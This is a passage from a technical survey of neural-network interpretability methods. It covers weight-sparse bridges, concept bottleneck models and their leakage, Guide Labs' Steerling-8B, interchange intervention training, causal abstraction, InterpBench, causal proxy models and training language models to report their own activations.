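The translation error could be small even if the translation loses a detail that later layers need. The two KL terms therefore compare the final predictions of mixed networks with those of the ordinary network. For example, if the ordinary network runs the first three steps and the weight-sparse network runs the rest, the prediction should match the ordinary network's. A four-layer network has eight steps, one attention and one feedforward step per layer, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures. Training uses only those that switch networks once.

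Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer ordinary network with two of the simple Python tasks. They first picked a unit in the weight-sparse partner that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They took the difference between its activations on the two kinds of string and used the bridge to translate that difference into a change in the ordinary network's activations. The ordinary network then became much more likely to close a string with a single mark when it had opened with a double one. The second test used a unit that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. Shifting it made the ordinary network more likely to put a colon after "return True", where a new line belongs, but the effect was smaller than in the first test.

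Both results show that the bridge can find a direction in the ordinary network that carries particular information. They are weaker evidence that the two networks use that information in the same way, because the losses compare the networks only between layers, so each layer could compute its result differently, and because Gao and colleagues chose both units by hand. The long-list mistake is arguably better evidence of a shared method, even though it involved no bridge, because Gao and colleagues predicted a specific failure from a weight-sparse circuit and then found it in ordinary networks.

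Gao and colleagues call the bridge results preliminary. They suggest training a bridged network only on a narrow kind of text that matters for safety, such as cases of deception or refusal, because covering everything a leading model does would take far too much compute.

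## Inserting a layer of named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, a person chooses the concepts before training, and training gives one layer of the network a unit for each of them. The prediction has to pass through that layer. With transcoders and weight-sparse networks, people work out what the parts mean only after training has produced them.

### From input to concepts to answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as *f*(*g*(*x*)). The neural network *g* turns an input *x*, such as a photograph, into a list of concept scores. The predictor *f*, often a weighted sum, computes the answer from those scores alone.

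Suppose a bird classifier has three concepts and these invented weights:

| | Red breast | Hooked beak | Webbed feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Hawk | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Duck | −1 | −1 | 4 |

In one photograph, a twig behind a robin's beak makes the beak look hooked, and the network gives the three concepts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Robin's total is 2.7 − 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.0, hawk's is 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2, and duck's is −1.3. The model answers "hawk" because the beak score added 2.4 to hawk's total. Someone who notices the twig can set the beak score to 0. Robin's total then rises to 2.6, hawk's falls to −0.2 and duck's becomes −0.5, so the model answers "robin".

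Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays, with 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The bottleneck models graded arthritis slightly more accurately than an ordinary network, but misidentified 20% to 24% of the bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. When the researchers replaced some of the mistaken concept scores with the true values, accuracy rose well above the ordinary network's.

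The lowest of those error rates on birds came from training *f* and *g* together, with one loss for the concepts and another for the answer. Training them together lets the answer loss influence the concept scores, which causes problems later.

Correcting a concept's score changes the model's prediction, but changing the concept in the real world may not have the same effect. In Koh and colleagues' example, raising the swelling score could raise the predicted severity of arthritis even if swelling does not affect the actual severity.

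How researchers label the concepts also affects what a unit stands for. In the bird data, if most crows had black wings, Koh and colleagues labelled every crow as having them. A unit can therefore predict "black wings" correctly by recognising crows, even in a photograph that hides the wings.

### Adding the layer to a finished network

This method needs concept labels on the training images, which few datasets have, and it retrains most of the network. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) instead replace only the last step of a trained network and leave the rest unchanged.

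For each concept, they collect 50 images that show it and 50 that do not, and run them all through the network. A linear classifier finds the boundary that best separates the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary becomes the concept's direction, *c*. The images do not have to come from the network's own training data. The concept's score for a new image with activations *h* is its projection onto that direction:

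score = (*h* · *c*) / (*c* · *c*)

If *h* is (4, 2) and the direction for "stripes" is (1, 1), the score is 6 / 2 = 3. The researchers then train a linear predictor on the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, so each class depends on few concepts.

Concepts can also come from text alone. CLIP, a network that gives pictures and their descriptions similar activations, can turn the word "stripes" into a direction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took hundreds of such words from a public database of everyday facts.

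If the chosen concepts do not hold enough information for the task, the researchers can freeze the existing model and train a second linear predictor, the residual predictor, on the network's full activations. The model then adds the outputs of the concept predictor and the residual predictor.

| Task | Original | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR10) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
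| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR100) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| 200 bird species | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |

Using 527 concepts from text raised the concepts-only score on CIFAR100 to 60.0%. With eight concepts, such as irregular streaks, a model distinguished benign from malignant skin lesions nearly as well as the original model (0.947 against 0.963 on a ranking score where 1 is perfect). Like Suh and Jha's figures, these measure correctness rather than agreement with the original model.

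Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, reproduced the findings that the method preserves performance and does not need labelled concept data. They could not reproduce the claim that people can improve the whole model by editing its concept weights.

### When the residual carries part of the decision

The residual predictor receives the same input as the original model's last step, and its output is added to the concept predictor's, so the concept weights explain only part of the result. On CIFAR100, the residual raised accuracy by 16 points, so it must have changed the answer on at least 16% of images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that it changes the answer only when the concept predictor is wrong, and they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. But when it corrects a wrong answer,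 the concept weights still explain the wrong answer rather than the model's final one.

Corrections also become less reliable. If information about the beak also reaches the output through the residual, setting the beak score to 0 blocks only one of the two routes. Koh and colleagues gave this as a reason to avoid side channels.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on its side channel. They replace the side channel's content with something that does not vary with the input, such as its average over the training data, and count how often the model's prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored poorly. Penalizing differences between predictions made with and without this replacement during training improved the score and made correcting the concepts more effective.

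Even a complete list of concepts may not remove the need for a side channel. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A weighted sum with a threshold *t* cannot compute this. With neither concept present the sum is 0, so *t* must be above 0. Each concept alone must push the sum above *t*, so both together push it above 2*t*, and the model outputs "yes" when it should output "no". A model with a linear predictor will therefore use its side channel, even though the concepts fully determine the answer. A neural network could compute the answer from the concepts alone, but people could not read how it combines them. Debot and Marra conclude that making the predictor easier to read can make the model rely more on parts that have no names.

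### When automatic labels give a faithful layer

A concept layer can be accurate even when its scores do not match the concepts they are named after. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept directions with random ones, and accuracy rose towards that of the original network as they added more. On CIFAR100, layers built from real concepts did only slightly better than layers built from the same number of random directions. Enough random mixtures of a network's activations preserve nearly all their information, so the final predictor can in effect recover the activations and make the same decisions as the original network.

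To test the concept scores directly, the study used simple images with known properties, such as a red striped square. The final predictor had to choose among 36 combinations of these properties. The researchers compared the usual trained predictor with a fixed rule that combines the concepts correctly. This rule works only if the scores measure the concepts they are named for.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept scores correct | Answers correct, trained predictor | Answers correct, fixed rule |
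|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another vision network | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every trained predictor was almost perfect, including the one built on Grounding DINO's labels, where the fixed rule did little better than guessing (2.8%). Grounding DINO's concept scores are high (85%), probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a detector that rarely finds anything is usually right.

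The random errors did almost no harm because nothing in the images predicted them. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive from the training gradient that the layer is faithful if the labels are accurate, or if their errors do not correlate with the network's features. Suppose an automatic labeller marks "boat" in every picture of water. Units that respond to water are then active whenever the labeller is wrong, so the layer learns to predict "boat" for any picture of water.

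Checking the condition requires the true labels, which people usually lack when they turn to automatic labels. The researchers suggest using the average correlation to choose between labellers, but the evidence is mixed. On their test images, Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3) and by far the worst result with the fixed rule.

In the second row of the table, the labels are right, but the images used to find the directions look unlike those in the task. People can detect this failure without concept labels. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart, and its performance predicted the errors in the concept scores, with a correlation above 0.9.

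### Leakage

A unit can predict its concept perfectly and still carry other information. Suppose the "red breast" unit outputs 0.91 for robins and 0.97 for bullfinches. Both scores mean that the breast is red, but the final predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces it to the training objective, which rewards each unit for encoding its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. In the worst case, one unit could encode the entire input.

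To measure leakage, they picked facts about each image that were not among the concepts. They trained one classifier to guess such a fact from the true concepts, and another to guess it from the true concepts plus the layer's activations. The leaked information is the drop in uncertainty between the first classifier and the second. On Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes, the layer of an ordinary concept bottleneck removed 18% of the uncertainty about wall and floor colour, and 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which is irrelevant to the task. A network trained without concepts removed 46% and 43%, respectively, so the concept layer filtered out some of this information but far from all of it.

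To prevent leakage, Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss that pulls each unit towards +3 when its concept is present and −3 when it is absent, whatever else is in the picture. They also add random noise to the units to drown out small differences. On Shapes3D this eliminated the measured leakage, and at the strictest setting accuracy at naming the object's shape fell from 100% to 30%. The chosen concepts contain little information about shape, so nearly all of the earlier accuracy had come from information that the concepts didn't cover. Explanations based on the units' labels would therefore have been wrong for almost every answer.

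Accuracy fell much less where the concepts suited the task, from 77.6% to 73.5% on bird species and from 91.1% to 88.7% on animals. The remedy for leakage did not work on every dataset. On CIFAR10, its strictest setting reduced the measured leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

Leakage also explains why corrections can backfire. To correct a concept, researchers overwrite its unit with a typical value for "present" or "absent", which deletes any other information the unit carried. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts in an ordinary bottleneck could increase its errors. Corrections were more reliable with their added loss.

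### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs built a concept layer into a language model from the start of training. The model, announced in *Steerling-8B* (2026), has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one.

The concept layer sits between the transformer's last layer and the step that scores each possible token. It splits the transformer's final activations, *h*, into three parts:

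*h* = known + discovered + residual

The known part draws on about 33,000 concepts with labels, and the discovered part on about 100,000 features that the model learned for itself. Each concept has a score between 0 and 1 and a fixed pattern of numbers, and each part is the sum of its concepts' patterns multiplied by their scores. The path from there to the output is linear, so a concept's contribution to a token's score is

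(concept's score) × (concept's pattern · token's pattern)

If "investing" has a score of 0.5 and its pattern gives 4 with the token "shares", it adds 2 to that token's score.

Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes an automatic system that extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into the list of concepts, and trained a labeller to mark which concepts appear in each short chunk of text. The labels apply to whole chunks, not to individual tokens, so training uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in the chunk. If a chunk has two tokens, each scored at 0.5 for a concept, that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

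In a small test on 34 concepts, people rated how well a name fitted the words most typical of its concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This supports the automatic names, but the test did not check whether the labeller's mistakes on ordinary text correlate with the model's features. Schmalwasser and colleagues identified that condition for layers added after training, and it probably matters here too.

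The contributions add up exactly to the output, as Guide Labs stresses, because the residual is whatever remains after subtracting the other two parts from *h*. The error terms in Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement models guarantee an exact sum in the same way. The size of the residual is more informative than the exact sum. Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept layer, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

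That 84% has two weaknesses. First, it includes the discovered features, which have no labels in training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that people interpret these features afterwards by looking at the words each one promotes. Second, it adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. If the known part adds 4 to a token's score, the discovered part subtracts 4 and the residual adds 1, the concept layer gets 89% of the credit, although its two parts cancel and the net score comes entirely from the residual.

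Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, used an earlier design that had no residual and passed only the known and discovered parts to the output. Guide Labs kept the residual in Steerling-8B because leaving it out reduced capability too much in smaller trials.

### The company's scaling results

Guide Labs trained models of many sizes with and without the concept layer, and reports that the layer lowers performance by a small amount that does not grow with model size. The layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B and 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B. The company estimates that the other models in its comparison used 2 to 16 times more compute.

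Four measures of interpretability improved with compute: how well the model detects labelled concepts, how separate the known and discovered parts are, how much of the output goes through the concept layer, and how well the words each concept promotes match its name. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that more parameters mainly improved detection and separation, while more text mainly improved the match with names.

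Training directly encourages the first three, so it is not very surprising that they improve with more training. The fourth is better evidence because no loss directly rewards it, though the judge was a language model. However, in the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, the known and discovered parts became much more entangled, and Guide Labs needed further training with a revised loss to reduce this.

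### Do the concepts drive the answers?

Any concept with a nonzero contribution changes the token scores in the model's final step. But the transformer does nearly all of its computing before that step, so it might reach an answer for reasons that no concept represents, and the concept layer would then only describe the answer by topic. An online forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions, which, taken literally, is wrong about the final step. Guide Labs itself says that its approach does not make the entire model understandable, and that a concept named "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender.

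Checking that the scores change when a concept is deleted at the last step tests little, because the change follows from the same arithmetic as the explanation. A more useful test is whether the affected words relate to the concept's name. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, words such as "ISBN" became less likely, as expected, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The company now blocks these increases when it suppresses a concept, but the concept's pattern still affects those words when the model runs normally.

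Steering tests the concepts earlier in the network. Guide Labs added a concept's pattern to the activations at every layer from a chosen point onwards, and a language model graded the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. Across 72 random concepts, the model at the end of its main training run scored 1.07 for presence, compared with 0.03 without steering and 0.91 when the prompt described the concept. Quality was 0.97 with steering and 1.59 with the prompt. For about a third of the concepts, no strength of steering raised the concept's own score much above zero. Many patterns in the final layer therefore had little meaning in the layers before it.

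Guide Labs attributed this to the absence of such changes in training, and added short phases that rewarded the model for responding to them. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised presence only from 1.21 to 1.24 and quality from 0.99 to 1.14. The final model scored 1.25 and 1.06. These results show that pushing on a concept usually brings its topic into the text. They are weaker evidence that the concept explains what the model writes without a push, partly because the extra phases rewarded the model for producing words typical of the concept. Interchange intervention training also rewards a network for responding correctly to internal changes, but it uses a causal model to specify the correct response.

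## Training a network to follow a given causal model

The labels in a concept bottleneck specify what each unit should represent, but not how the output should respond when a unit changes. A causal model specifies both. Researchers can set a variable in the causal model to a new value, make the corresponding change in the matching part of the network, and train the network until the two produce the same output.

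### Swapping activations between inputs

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. Researchers run the network on the source and record its activations at one chosen place. They then run it on the base, replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and let the later layers finish the computation. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software library for such experiments, uses "The capital of Spain is" as the base and "The capital of Italy is" as the source. If the chosen activations encode the country, and the later layers read it from there, the network should now output "Rome".

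For a model M with a part V, a base *b* and a source *s*, we can write this as

IntInv(M, *b*, *s*, V) = the output of M on *b* when V is set to the value it takes on *s*

M can also be a causal model, with V as one of its variables, so researchers can do the same thing to both and compare the results. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use this to define causal abstraction. Let C be the causal model, N the network, and Π(V) the part of the network that researchers have matched with the variable V. They call this matching the alignment. Let κ be the step that turns the network's output scores into an answer, for example by picking the highest. C is a causal abstraction of N if, for every *b* and *s*,

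IntInv(C, *b*, *s*, V) = κ(IntInv(N, *b*, *s*, Π(V)))

When *b* and *s* are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the condition also requires the network to give the causal model's answer on every ordinary input. If there are several variables, Geiger and colleagues check them one at a time.

Few networks meet this condition exactly. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how close a network comes. It is the share of pairs on which the two sides agree:

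accuracy = (1/*n*²) Σ 1[ IntInv(C, *b*, *s*, V) = κ(IntInv(N, *b*, *s*, Π(V))) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of the *n* possible inputs, and 1[ ] is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Most tasks have too many pairs to check them all, so researchers estimate the accuracy from a random sample.

This test is stricter than probing. In the pyvene paper, the language model Pythia 6.9B completed sentences such as "Sarah walked because" with "he" or "she". A linear probe could read the gender from the activations at almost every layer and word. The researchers also looked for a single direction that would change the pronoun when they swapped the activations along it between a sentence with a man's name and one with a woman's. This worked at far fewer layers and words.

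### A network that computes "and" the wrong way

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a causal model of the logical operation "and", which is true only if both inputs are true:

- V₁ = first input
- V₂ = second input
- Output = V₁ and V₂

Their network has two hidden units, takes inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ that are each 0 or 1, and answers "true" if its score is above 0:

unit 1 = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂

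unit 2 = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

score = unit 1 + unit 2 − 1

The score is 0.05 for the input (1, 1), −0.5 for (1, 0), −0.45 for (0, 1) and −1 for (0, 0), so every answer is right. The alignment matches V₁ with unit 1 and V₂ with unit 2.

Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and we swap V₁. In the causal model, V₁ becomes 1 and V₂ is already 1, so the output is true. In the network, unit 1 becomes 0.45 and unit 2 stays at 0.5, so the score is −0.05 and the output is false. No single input could produce this pair of unit values, so testing the network only on ordinary inputs would never reveal the problem.

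With four inputs there are 16 ordered pairs for each variable, or 32 interventions in all. The network fails whenever the two units take their values from one of these combinations of inputs:

| Unit 1 computed from | Unit 2 computed from | Score before training | Score after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.05 | 0.13 |

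Each combination comes up twice, once when researchers swap unit 1 and once when they swap unit 2. The network therefore fails 6 of the 32 interventions, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

The failures come from the two weights of 0.05, which give each unit a little of the other unit's input. The network depends on these contributions to get (1, 1) right, because without them the units would sum to 0.95, below the threshold of 1.

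### Turning the test into a training objective

Interchange intervention training uses the causal model's answer after a swap as the correct label for the network after the matching swap. The network's loss is

Σ Loss( IntInv(C, *b*, *s*, V), IntInv(N, *b*, *s*, Π(V)) )

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs and Loss is an ordinary measure of error. Training usually also includes the standard loss on unmodified inputs. Because the network runs on both the base and the source, weights that come before the swap receive two corrections, one from each run.

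If this loss is zero over all pairs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. No term in the sum can be negative, so a total of zero means every term is zero. If Loss is zero only when the network's answer is correct, then the network gives the causal model's answer for every base and source, as the definition of causal abstraction requires.

In practice, training doesn't reach the limit this guarantee describes. Researchers train on only a sample of pairs, and a loss based on probabilities reaches zero only if the network is completely certain. They therefore rely on the accuracy they measure on new pairs.

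The converse is false, as the "and" network shows. Geiger and colleagues applied one update, using the pair whose score was −0.05. The new weights are

unit 1 = 0.5012*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂

unit 2 = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5512*x*₂

score = 1.0231 × unit 1 + 1.0256 × unit 2 − 0.9488

All 32 interventions and the four ordinary inputs now give the right answer. The loss is still well above zero because a score of 0.13 corresponds to a probability of only about 53% for "true". The two leaks of 0.05 remain because the inputs they multiply were 0 in that update, but they no longer matter, since the network can reach the threshold without them. A causal abstraction can therefore hold even if a unit carries some information that its variable doesn't.

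### Results on three tasks

In MNIST-PVR, each input is a square of four handwritten digits. The top left digit determines which of the others is the answer: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 means bottom left, and 7 to 9 means bottom right. The causal model has a variable for the value of each digit and a rule that picks one. Geiger and colleagues matched each variable with a quarter of an early layer in ResNet18, an image classifier. The training data left out certain digits in certain positions, such as a 5 at the bottom left, and the test measured whether the network could answer correctly when they appeared.

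Two other methods that use the same causal model served as comparisons. Multi-task training trains the network so that each variable can be read from the activations matched to it, much as training with concept labels does. Data augmentation cuts quarters out of some images, pastes them into others and uses the causal model to label the new images.

| Training | Correct answers on the test | Interchange intervention accuracy on the test |
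|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange, swaps within one position only | 0.09% | 16.88% |
| Interchange, swaps between positions too | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange and multi-task | 96.01% | 96.64% |

The fourth row is important because interchange training failed completely until the researchers also swapped activations between positions, for example by putting the top right digit's activations in the bottom left quarter. These swaps train the later layers on digits in positions where they never appear in the training images. The success therefore depended on training the network to treat all four positions alike, and data augmentation gave most of the same benefit by editing only the images. Multi-task training achieved nothing on its own, because a variable can be readable from a layer even if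 the rest of the network uses it incorrectly.

In the second task, ReaSCAN, the network receives a command such as "walk to the small yellow circle" and a grid of objects, and must output the right sequence of moves. The causal model finds the size, colour and shape in the command, locates the object, and calculates how far away it is horizontally and vertically. The researchers assigned 25 activations to each property and 50 to each distance. The table shows how often the network got the whole sequence right on four kinds of new example.

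| Training | New colour and shape pair | New size and shape pair | New direction | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Multi-task | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Interchange | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| Interchange and multi-task | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

Interchange training helped, but the best network still failed most examples with new directions or longer sequences. Its interchange intervention accuracy was 11.8% for new directions and 8.5% for longer sequences, so the causal model is not a good description of what the network does in those cases.

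In the third task, MQNLI, the network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The causal model first works out how "happily eats some stale bread" relates to "eat some bread", then uses the result to relate the full sentences. Geiger and colleagues matched this intermediate result to BERT's activations above the first sentence's verb during training. When they used activations from the sixth layer or later, the network scored nearly 100% on both the task and interchange interventions.

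The network trained with data augmentation also answered MQNLI questions almost perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low, so the causal model describes its internal workings poorly. Interchange training unsurprisingly does better on the measure it optimises, although the researchers tested it on new examples. Its gains in correct answers on the first two tasks are more independent evidence that the method does something useful.

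### Predicting blood glucose

These tasks are artificial, and their causal models are exactly right because the same rules generate the correct answers. Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, tried a medical problem, predicting the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes after breakfast. Their causal model was a simulator that US regulators accept as a substitute for some preclinical trials. It tracks 13 variables, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. They built a network from 13 small modules, matched each module with one variable, and connected the modules in the same way as the variables.

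Interchange training reduced the typical error by about 16 mg/dL for predictions 30 minutes ahead and 23 mg/dL for 45 minutes, compared with standard training of the same network. The improvements at one and two hours were smaller. The loss splits into a part for each variable, so researchers can see which steps of the simulator the network has captured well.

All the patients were simulated, so the experiment shows that the network learned to imitate a simulator, not that it predicts real patients' glucose better. Esponera and Cinà warn that if the causal model is wrong, training will impose the model's errors on the network. Their own example carries this risk because they used the 2008 version of the simulator, and earlier research had found that its rate of dangerously low glucose did not fully match clinical trials. They also deleted two of the simulator's feedback terms, because the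 method needs a causal model without loops.

### Who supplies the causal model and the alignment?

Researchers can use this method only if they already know the intermediate steps of a task. That is realistic for arithmetic or for a well-studied part of the body, but nobody has a causal model of everything involved in predicting the next word of ordinary text. Finding suitable variables in data, instead of writing them down in advance, is a separate problem.

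Researchers must also choose where in the network to place each variable, and the choice affects the results. On MNIST-PVR, the method worked only when each quarter of the layer lay directly above its own part of the image, and it failed in layers near the output. On MQNLI, matching the variable with BERT's first few layers reduced accuracy. Geiger and colleagues report that the choice also substantially affects performance on ReaSCAN.

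In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) describes a system that learns to predict the effects of changing its own components without using a causal model. It disables or replaces components, alone and in pairs, records the effects, and trains a predictor on the results. As the number of pairs it tried rose from 4 to 56, the predictor's average error on untried interventions fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The predictor identified components that can substitute for each other, but did not reliably identify those that matter only in combination. Because it has no names for anything, it can predict the effect of damaging a component but can't explain what the component represents.

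### Parts of the network outside the alignment

A network can pass every interchange intervention and still compute part of its answer somewhere else, because the training only ever swaps parts that match a variable. Suppose the causal model computes V = 3*x* and outputs V + 2. A network has three units that hold 3*x*, *x* and *x*, and its output is

unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 + 2

The last two units cancel, so the output is right. If *x* is 2 in the base and 5 in the source, swapping unit 1 gives 15 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 17, which is also right. But swapping unit 2 gives 6 + 5 − 2 + 2 = 11, whereas swapping a part that plays no role should leave the answer at 8. Nothing in the causal model corresponds to this effect.

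Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found this problem in trained transformers and added a second loss to prevent it:

Σ Loss( *y*, IntInv(N, *b*, *s*, U) )

Here U is a part of the network that matches no variable in the causal model, and *y* is the correct answer for the base. The loss penalises the network whenever swapping U changes its answer. U can still add a constant to the output, because a constant is the same for the base and the source.

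Gupta and colleagues wanted to test methods for finding circuits on networks whose inner workings they already knew. The existing tool Tracr compiles programs in the RASP language directly into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero and the results look nothing like an ordinary trained network. So they used the compiled networks as causal models and trained other transformers, with more typical weights, to follow them. They made 85 transformers this way, and one more that follows a known circuit for working out which of two people receives a gift.

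Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until the models agreed with their causal models on 100% of swaps of matched parts and still gave the right answer on 100% of swaps of other parts. Without the loss for the second condition, some parts that should have been irrelevant had large effects on the output. Replacing an irrelevant part's activations with their average did not change the output, but setting them to zero did. Gupta and colleagues say this might mean that the circuits are not entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

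On the benchmark, ACDC, which searches for a circuit by intervening on connections, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which relies on gradients. The two had performed about equally in earlier comparisons on circuits that people had worked out by hand. Part of this gap may come from the benchmark's models, which have unusually small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained them to perfect accuracy. The models are also tiny and do only one task each, so success on them does not guarantee that a method works on a large language model.

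### Copying an original's responses

So far, a person has supplied the causal model, and training has produced a new network, so there was no existing network to explain. If an existing network supplies the labels, the same training can produce a surrogate for it.

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, did this for networks that rate restaurant reviews from one to five stars. They wanted to predict how a network's rating would change if, for example, the review had criticised the food instead of praising it. They used 2,299 real reviews, together with versions that people had edited to change only the opinion of the food, the service, the noise or the ambience.

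The surrogate, or causal proxy model, starts as a copy of the original and trains on two objectives:

- On an ordinary review *x*, its output must match the original's output on *x*.
- On *x* with the "food" activations taken from some other review that criticises the food, its output must match the original's output on the edited version of *x*.

The swap is the surrogate's only information that the food was bad, so it has to learn to store the opinion of the food in that one place. In the BERT version, this place is 192 numbers at the tenth layer. The researchers also trained a simpler version that receives a special token naming the change instead of a swap.

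The test measured the distance between the change each surrogate predicted in the original model's five output scores and the actual change. For BERT, the average distance was 0.45 for both surrogates, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. A surrogate that predicted the four opinions and then combined them in a simple formula, like a concept bottleneck, had an average distance of 0.73. Training it on the edited reviews as well hardly helped, so most of the improvement came from the new objective, not from more data.

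If a language model can write the edited review, though, researchers can run the original network on it directly. Wu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3. The method was nearly as accurate as the swap-based surrogate for GPT-2 (an error of 0.43 against 0.41) and more accurate for an older recurrent network (0.49 against 0.54). It also needed no training and no surrogate that might differ from the original network.

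The surrogates rated reviews about as well as the originals. For BERT, the F1 score was 0.69 with swaps and 0.70 for the original. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest using the surrogate in place of the original, which answers Rudin's objection to keeping both. The surrogate also predicted its own responses better than the original's, with an error of 0.38 against 0.45. This makes sense, because training forced only the surrogate to store each opinion in a known place. The surrogate is evidence about what the original would answer, but not about where or how the original represents food.

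Causal distillation comes closer to copying the inner workings. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) matches groups of neurons in the student with groups in the teacher, performs the same swap in both, and trains the student to give the teacher's output. The teacher takes the place of the causal model. This loss is added to three standard ones: predicting missing words, matching the teacher's ordinary outputs and matching its activations. According to Esponera and Cinà, the method improved BERT students on predicting missing words and on several language benchmarks. A smaller network is not necessarily readable, but the same loss could train a readable surrogate. It is a stricter objective than matching outputs, which Suh and Jha used for their logic networks.

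*MCD* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that handle both images and text, but changes the input instead of the activations. The student must match the teacher's prediction when given only the important evidence, and removing that evidence must change the student's prediction in the same way as it changes the teacher's.

### Training a model to report its own activations

Swapping or overwriting activations can also test whether a model's reports about itself are true. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained language models to report one of their own internal values, such as a particular neuron's activation at a particular word. After ordinary training on the correct values, the models' reports correlated strongly with the actual values on new text.

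However, when the researchers overwrote the activation with a different number, the reports often did not change to match. For neurons in late layers, the reports usually correlated with the new value no better than chance. The model had learned to estimate the activation from other information in the text, without using the activation itself. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass.

To fix it, they overwrote the activation with random values during training and taught the model to report those values too. The full loss is

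*w* × (error on natural values) + (1 − *w*) × (error on overwritten values) + β × (change in the model's ordinary predictions)

The last term stops training from damaging the model's other behavior. In the causal model behind this loss, the report equals the activation. The new training made the reports match overwritten values much more closely, mostly for middle layers, and kept them accurate on natural values. It also helped on unfamiliar text, especially where ordinary training had done worst, such as on Bengali. The ability carried over to new positions in a text but not to neurons or layers the model had not trained on.

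### Starting from a known algorithm

Interchange training starts with a network that has no particular structure and pushes it towards a causal model. The texture classifier by Zhang and colleagues instead starts with weights that carry out a known algorithm, the scattering transform. The transform applies filters to an image, each of which responds to ripples of a certain width and direction. It then discards the sign of the responses, filters them again, and averages the result over an area. A single final layer uses these averages, which describe the texture, to choose a class.

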